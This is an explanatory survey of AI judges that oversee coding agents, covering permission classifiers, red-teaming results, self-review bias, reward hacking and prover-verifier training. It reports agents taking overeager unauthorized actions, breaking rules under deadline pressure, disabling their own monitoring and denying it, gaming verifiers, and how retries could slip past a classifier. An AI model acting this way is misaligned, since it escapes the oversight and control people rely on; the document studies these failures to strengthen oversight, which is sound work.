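Anthropic measured auto mode's mistakes on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning about the flagged actions removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the misses. Without that reasoning, the gate would block about one in 12 harmless actions.

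The 17% figure means auto mode missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or Anthropic flagged afterward, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

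If 10 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would block about 8 of those 10 and about 40 harmless ones. Most denials would be mistakes, as with the chatbot classifiers, but here the agent usually only has to try once more after a false alarm.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The denial rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the team added destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

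Auto-review's 90.3% doesn't show that it is a better judge than auto mode, which scored 83% on overeager actions. OpenAI tested with artificial actions, which may be easier to recognize than the real ones Anthropic used. Auto mode itself caught 94.3% of the artificial data leaks.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, and OpenAI compared its decisions with what users had approved. If those users approved commands without reading them, some of Auto-review's denials may have been correct. The approval rate therefore shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts the work, but it doesn't measure how often its decisions are correct.

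### Auto mode against 1,053 people

The relevant safety question is whether these judges do better than the people they replace. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

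The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding one of these testers as a second check would hardly have helped. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

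The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Even early on, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session explains only part of the result. They may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", failed to understand the commands, or been less careful because the code wasn't theirs.

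The study included only dangerous commands, so a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% is impressive because auto mode also blocks few harmless actions, but Anthropic measured that separately, several months earlier. The study also doesn't compare auto mode with an expert who reads every command. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for users who review each action carefully.

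Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, users chose the mode. If they preferred manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if human and automated reviewers were equally good.

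### Why the companies cap retries

The session continues after a denial. In Claude Code, the agent sees that the classifier blocked the action, and its instructions are to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. Codex gives similar instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. Letting the agent continue makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also gives an overeager or hijacked agent another chance.

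Both companies therefore limit the number of denials. Auto mode pauses and returns to manual approval after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total. Codex stops after 3 in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews, counting only actions since the user's latest request.

A limit matters because each additional try raises the chance that a dangerous action gets through. If a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent tries three, the judge blocks all three with probability 0.83³, or about 57%, assuming the tries are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 43%. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of tries, for auto mode's miss rate and for the 9.7% that Auto-review missed in OpenAI's test.

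| Tries | Judge misses 17% | Judge misses 9.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 3 | 43% | 26% |
| 10 | 84% | 64% |
| 20 | 98% | 87% |

An agent can reach the higher limits because any approved action resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent doing harmless work should rarely reach them, since at a false positive rate of 0.4% it would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to collect 20 false denials.

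Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide. If an agent submits the same command again, the judge will probably make the same decision. In the extreme case, a judge would always miss the same 17% of actions and always block the rest, so repeating a blocked action would never work. The kind of mistake Anthropic found most often could easily persist this way, because a classifier that misreads what a user agreed to may misread it again.

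An agent that changes its requests after each denial could do better against the judge than the table suggests, even if it is only trying to finish its task. How much it learns depends on the feedback it gets. Auto-review returns its reasons, which help Codex find a safer alternative but could also help it write a request that passes. OpenAI says it watches for attempts to game the reviewer. Claude Code also used to return a written explanation, but since version 2.1.208 most sessions return only "Blocked by classifier". The agent then has less information to exploit, but also less help finding a safe alternative.

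The user can still overrule a denial. In Codex, the user's approval covers only the exact action and one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The cap works best when somebody is there to take over. In sessions without a user to ask, Claude Code originally ended the run when the agent reached the cap. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, so the cap no longer limits the number of attempts in the sessions that people watch least.

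### Tests by other organizations

In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, describes looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifier. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the code repository. Apollo then tested the new version with both the shared attacks and others that Anthropic had never had access to.

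On the attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But Apollo hadn't designed the unseen attacks to beat the new version. An attacker who adapted to the new classifier might have more success, as happened with KataGo, whose defenses worked well against existing adversaries but lost to ones trained against them.

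Anthropic also hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each on every model:

| Models | Successful attacks without the judge | Successful attacks with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (auto mode) | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Auto-review) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The test provides little evidence about whether auto mode's judge helped, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Anthropic still presents the result of zero successful attacks as a success for auto mode. The results are better evidence for OpenAI's judge, which stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test didn't include either company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

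The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) responded to these claims in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement. He agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried most about prompt injection and asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had gotten past auto mode in most of his attempts, though Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the samples were as small as five runs. All three recommend isolating the agent instead of relying on the classifier.

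An independent test of overeager behavior already existed. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in four kinds of maintenance work, such as canceling old jobs on a computing cluster. Fixed rules defined which jobs or files each request covered. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a language model labeled each as authorized or unauthorized. (A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.)

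| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no gate. The difference is only four tasks, and the team ran each task once, so it could be luck.

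Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They made the requests ambiguous on purpose and put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, which is probably rare in ordinary work. They also tested only one model, on artificial tasks, with the classifier as it was in April. Still, their findings fit Anthropic's account of its misses. The classifier is weakest when an action's safety depends on which job or file the user meant, and it has to judge that without seeing the tool results that might settle the question.

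### What the judges can't guarantee

Both companies say their judges reduce risk without eliminating it. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

Fixed rules are more dependable. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish code yet, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publication, but the message may be lost when Claude Code shortens the record of a long session. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that rules forbidding an action apply before the classifier runs, so a user who needs a guarantee can write such a rule. Anthropic has also instructed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. A user who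 wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Auto-review judges only individual requests to leave the sandbox, so it isn't meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Researchers who study this danger often have a weaker but more trusted model monitor a stronger one. Monitoring more of an agent's behavior can also help, but it may detect a problem too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can stop a conversation after detecting a problem but can't undo what the agent has already done.

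The proposer also has to be unable to tamper with the judge. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, and one then denied it. Claude Code tries to prevent this by sending changes to its own settings to the classifier, even if a user's rule would allow them. By default, the classifier also blocks changes to the saved record of the session. A project's settings files can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks, but they can loosen supervision in smaller ways, such as allowing particular commands in advance.

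## Code review when writer and reviewer are the same model

A code reviewer has more time than an approval model, which judges a command before it runs. The reviewer judges a finished change before it becomes part of a project, and a person usually makes the final decision. OpenAI uses the same underlying model for both writing and reviewing code, with Codex writing it and a version of Codex trained as a reviewer commenting on pull requests. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside.

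### Why the reviewer reports fewer bugs than it could

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they favored precision, the share of comments that are right, over recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports. Developers, like the F-16 pilots, may stop using a system that raises too many false alarms. By their formula, a comment is worth posting if this is positive:

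P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes a developer 5 minutes, and a false alarm does damage worth another 10.

| Time the comment saves if it is right | Worth posting if the chance that it is right is above |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 4 minutes | Never worth posting |

A doubtful warning about a serious bug can therefore be worth posting, while a correct remark about a typo may not be. Teams can adjust this trade-off with written instructions in their repository. The judges that OpenAI uses to train Codex favor catching bugs over avoiding false alarms, because no developer has to read those alarms. A reviewer that favors precision misses some bugs, so a review without comments doesn't mean the code has none, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will assume it does.

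### What the repository and code execution added

Most earlier AI reviewers read only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. A diff may show that a function now returns an empty list instead of an error, but not the code elsewhere that relies on the error. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many useful comments on changes to popular open-source projects but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let it search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

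Both kinds of error fell because the reviewer had more information, which a stricter threshold can't provide. Running the code also makes the reviewer more independent of the writer. If they share a false belief about how a library behaves, running the code might reveal it, while rereading it won't.

### What the figures show about the verification gap

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. If each pull request that received comments had only one, reviews would change about 17% of Codex's pull requests. The model evidently finds problems in its own code that it didn't fix while writing.

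Trębacz and colleagues tested how well a new reviewer could find problems with a limited number of tokens. They used problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the tokens needed to write a change, the new reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems. This is direct evidence of a verification gap. A single failing case may be enough to show that a change is wrong, whereas writing a correct one may take a broad search.

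Recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code as the budget shrank. Codex may already have fixed the mistakes it easily notices, leaving harder ones for the reviewer, or the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Neither measurement includes bugs that no version of the reviewer has found. If the writer and reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer doesn't comment on the bug, so the bug can't lower the 46% or enter a test set built from earlier comments. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean measure of whether the model is learning to get past its own checks. They take the similar usefulness of comments on Codex's code and human code as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened much. That comparison would show whether the reviewer had become useless on Codex's code, but not whether it always missed the same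 kind of bug.

When researchers know where the bugs are, they can measure how many a reviewer misses, and the results are less encouraging. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python functions and kept 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. A GPT-5.6 model flagged only 10.7% of them in a single reading. These were hard cases, because the visible tests had already removed the easy bugs. Many of the bugs may also have been impossible to catch. Two AI raters judged that the specification left the correct behavior open in 44 of the 57 faulty functions that three families of reviewers never flagged.

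The gap also varies by task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles such as sudoku. It helped less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Code review involves both kinds of work. A reviewer can test a program's logic by running it, but it has to know the current tax rate to notice that the program uses last year's.

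### When two checks make the same mistakes

Suppose Codex's own check while writing misses 10% of bugs, and the reviewer also misses 10%. The share that gets past both depends on how often the reviewer misses the bugs that Codex missed.

| Share of Codex's misses that the reviewer also misses | Bugs that pass both checks, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% (errors coincide) | 100 |

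If two checks each have a 10% miss rate, their combined miss rate is 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they coincide, in which case the reviewer adds no protection. Testing each check separately can't reveal how much their errors overlap, because it measures only the individual miss rates.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models share errors in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

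similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with two options, these models would also both be wrong 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

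Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers to thousands of hard questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

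Choosing a reviewer from another company may not prevent shared mistakes for long. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. These were older models answering multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for current coding agents.

### Judges that pass their own failing code

A model may also favor its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using unit tests to determine the correct verdicts. Twelve models wrote programs and then judged whether each program would pass each test. The table compares how often a judge wrongly passed its own failing code with how often it did so for failing code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

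| Judge | Overall accuracy | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio, but it was also the most accurate judge. It may fail mainly on hard problems, and if it misunderstands a problem while writing, it will probably misunderstand it again while judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore argues for comparing a judge's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdict on a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty and judge quality, so confusion about hard problems probably doesn't fully explain it.

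A model reviewing its own code may miss a bug because it favors its own work or because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused the bug. Disguising who wrote the code might reduce favoritism, but a shared misunderstanding calls for a different judge or for testing the code. In a separate experiment on instruction-following, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

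### Does a separate call still help?

The easiest way to separate the two roles is to send the code to the same model in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same code changes in a new conversation and in the one where the model had written them. In a new conversation, 99% of the time the models rated a change that passed its tests higher than one that failed. That figure fell to 92% when they were asked for the rating later in the original conversation, and to 89% when they wrote and rated the change in a single reply. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure change in its original conversation as in a new one.

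Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did giving it more time to reason. The bias mostly disappeared when models rated others' code. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on ready-made examples could therefore greatly overestimate how well it reviews its own code.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from a new conversation. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Opus reviewed this work only slightly better in a new conversation than in the original one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The benefit may have been small because the errors were planted, so Opus wasn't defending its own mistakes.

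Two new reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates these effects a little further. Two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets without running any code. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

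| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs in a separate call, it fixed 21 and broke 6, so the review clearly helped. It fixed 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13, so a different model is not always a better reviewer, especially if it is weaker than the writer. The reviewers in this experiment replaced the draft with their own final version. A reviewer that only comments, like OpenAI's, would probably do less damage.

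Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself, perhaps because it had already checked its work while writing. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, and these models gained little from checking their answers again. Older models, which used such phrases in 1% to 2% of answers, gained more.

Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of a judge as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share that are right without a judge. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is 9 points. In their experiments, judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers resembled their own.

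Running the same reviewer repeatedly helps less than its miss rate on a single reading suggests. In Dong's study, eight readings by the GPT-5.6 model together flagged 30.0% of the faulty functions, while one reading flagged 10.7%. Eight independent readings would have flagged about 60%. The model's eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions.

A different kind of check can come much closer to independence. Dong also planted faults in scientific data and compared a model reviewer with an ordinary program that tested the data against its documentation. The program flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Two independent checks with the same detection rates would have flagged about 114 together.

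### A verdict that doesn't control the action

Even a correct judgment protects nobody if the agent doesn't act on it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three openly available models 60 scenarios in which an action was possible but against policy. They sometimes asked the model whether to allow or block the action, and sometimes asked it to choose its next step. In 16 scenarios, Qwen3 correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. Mistral did the same in 35, and Gemma in all 60.

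To find out why, the team changed the models' activations while the models were running. One change pushed the model's internal judgment toward "block", and another pushed directly against the forbidden action. At the same strength, the first change reliably altered the verdict but had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the preferred action as the second. The models still had information about safety when they chose an action, but the processes behind their verdicts had little effect on the choice.

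In a simulation, writing "block" instead of "allow" in the prompt had a large effect on which action a model preferred. Changing the model's internal judgment had at most about 11% as much effect. A verdict from a separate call can therefore influence an agent in a way that its own unstated judgment may not, even if the same model produces both. The experiment didn't measure how often agents break rules in practice. Software that refuses to merge a rejected change is even safer, because it works whatever the agent prefers.

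### Keeping task pressure away from the decision

A judge that reads the same urgent messages as the agent may make the same excuses. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. After learning that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, it explained that no permitted route existed.

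Asking the agent to criticize its own plan didn't help. GPT-4o followed 54.5% of its safety rules under high pressure without self-criticism and 52.9% with it. In preliminary tests, a separate verifier that checked the plan before the agent carried it out improved results by only 3.2%.

Jiang and Tang propose "pressure isolation", in which the part of the system that makes decisions doesn't receive urgent messages or deal directly with failing tools. The table shows the share of safety rules that agents followed.

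| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% |

Isolation recovered about 40% of Gemini's loss, but only about 20% of Qwen's and 10% of GPT-4o's. It also requires designers to decide which information counts as pressure. A deadline may lead an agent to break a rule, but the agent still needs the deadline to tell the user that no permitted plan can meet it.

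## Training a model on its judge's verdicts

If developers use a judge's verdicts to train the proposer through reinforcement learning, each answer the judge wrongly accepts makes the proposer more likely to produce similar answers. A code reviewer's comment, by contrast, may change one pull request but doesn't change the model that wrote the code.

### How a rare mistake becomes a habit

Suppose a model can't solve a certain kind of problem, but the judge wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of its answers. A gate that checks one answer per problem lets a wrong answer through on one in 1,000 problems, however long it runs. Best-of-10 sampling raises that rate to about 1%. Training on the judge's verdicts rewards only these wrongly accepted answers. If each round of training doubles their odds, they make up about half of the model's answers after 10 rounds and 99.9% after 20.

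*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a real example of this kind of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. After training, they often just listed each example's label, and the judge accepted this because it checked only whether the labels were right.

The same paper works out when the reward can rise while the model gets worse. Let *p* be the share of answers the judge accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge accepts every right answer, the share of answers that are right is

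*p*(1 − *q*)

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of answers early in training and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are right. If it later accepts 70% and 25% of those are wrong, only 52.5% are right. The reward has risen by 10 percentage points even though the model has become slightly worse.

Accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Whatever helps right answers pass may also help wrong ones. For example, a model that learns the format the judge expects may gain more wrong answers that pass than right ones. This second effect can also lower *q*, so the errors don't always keep growing.

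Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reward hacking grew during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the judge's newly credited criteria were rejected by all three judges on a stronger panel.

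| Judge used in training | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

An ordinary accuracy test would have understated the difference between these judges. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate was about twice GPT-OSS-120B's in medicine and almost four times as high in science. During training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. The kinds of mistakes hardly changed during training, and the most common was crediting an answer that met only one part of a requirement.

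On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. But a stronger judge can't make up for a bad list of criteria. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model to the original, while judges that rated the answers without them preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

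An overly generous judge can teach a model to cheat, while an overly strict one may waste the training run. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against several deliberately flawed judges for 150 steps, while an exact judge scored every output. The model exploited judges that were too generous about something it was able to do. An overly strict judge, which rewarded only final outcomes, gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and the exact judge's score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714. Training on the exact judge's scores instead raised it to 0.871.

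### Why training exposes a judge's weaknesses

FAR AI, a research nonprofit whose staff worked on the attacks against KataGo, made a general argument about this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper systems to train or check it. FAR AI assumed that these helpers have exploitable weaknesses, as all machine learning systems seemed to, and examined when the main system is likely to exploit them.

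Whether a model exploits its judge's mistakes depends on its incentive and its ability to do so. If the judge provides the training signal, the model has an incentive, because exploiting a mistake earns the same reward as doing the task. The model doesn't have to understand the judge or intend to deceive it, because training can find the exploit by trial and error. The model's ability depends on how much computing power it has and whether it can query the judge or see the judge's parameters.

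FAR AI rated the risk as high for learned reward models, though it described its ratings as subjective. People can correct a reward model during training, but the main system may find new exploits faster than they can fix them. FAR AI rated the risk as low to medium for auditing tools that don't supply a training signal, and for training a model to imitate people. Imitation is safer because the model only has to match examples of human work, but this also limits it to roughly human performance.

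A more accurate judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested a small model that checks math answers. Misleading text placed ahead of the answer fooled it 21.7% of the time before the researchers trained it for this task, and 35% afterward.

A deceptive model that hasn't trained against a judge may be much less successful at fooling it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions for up to 12 rounds against a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The experiment tested only these two strategies, so it doesn't show how well Sonnet would do if it trained on Haiku's verdicts.

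### Prover-verifier games

One remedy is to train the judge on deceptive answers as well as honest ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

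In the game, a large model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller one called the verifier scores them. The prover has two roles. As the helpful prover, it tries to write right solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it tries to write convincing wrong ones. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
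2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles. In the main experiment, this stage stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

Both models restart from their original parameters each round. Only the mix of solutions used to train the verifier changes between rounds, as solutions from newer provers replace some of the older ones.

The prover's reward depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

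- If *v* is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is *v*.
- If *v* is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −*v*.
- If *v* is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

A solution with a *v* of 1.5 therefore earns the helpful prover 1.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover's rewards are reversed. An answer key determines which solutions are right, so the helpful prover can't earn a reward just by fooling the verifier.

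Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against verifiers of different sizes. After the initial round, no attacker learned within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Some attackers could still fool a verifier built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round 4.

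But a bigger verifier wasn't always better. One as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable.

Solutions that were easier for the verifier to check were also easier for people to check. Over the rounds, people given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were right. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the team says may have been flawed.

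Training the helpful prover on its verifier's verdicts made it less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. They avoid most of this loss by splitting the prover's work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

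| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI did. They suggest that their ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Even if people do, a translation may give a valid argument that the solver never used, so people could use it to check the answer without learning how the solver reached it.

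Other projects train one model as both proposer and judge at once, which creates new ways to cheat. *V1* (2026) warns that if the judge trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the model may start submitting empty ones, because the judge is rewarded for recognizing wrong solutions and empty ones are easy to recognize. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the risk is instead that the judge becomes too generous, since approving more often raises the proposer's reward. Training the judge on examples with known labels didn't fully solve this, so the method also penalizes high approval rates for items that fail.

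### MONA: approval instead of outcomes

Prover-verifier games need problems with known answers. Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is meant for tasks where an agent might carry out a harmful multi-step plan that nobody would recognize as harmful. It changes which rewards can influence each step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step *i* to increase the total of all the rewards from then on:

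*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ

Here *t* is the last step. (Later rewards often count for somewhat less.) An agent can therefore learn to do something at step 1 that makes it easier to cheat at step 5. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, *A*ᵢ:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

The overseer estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

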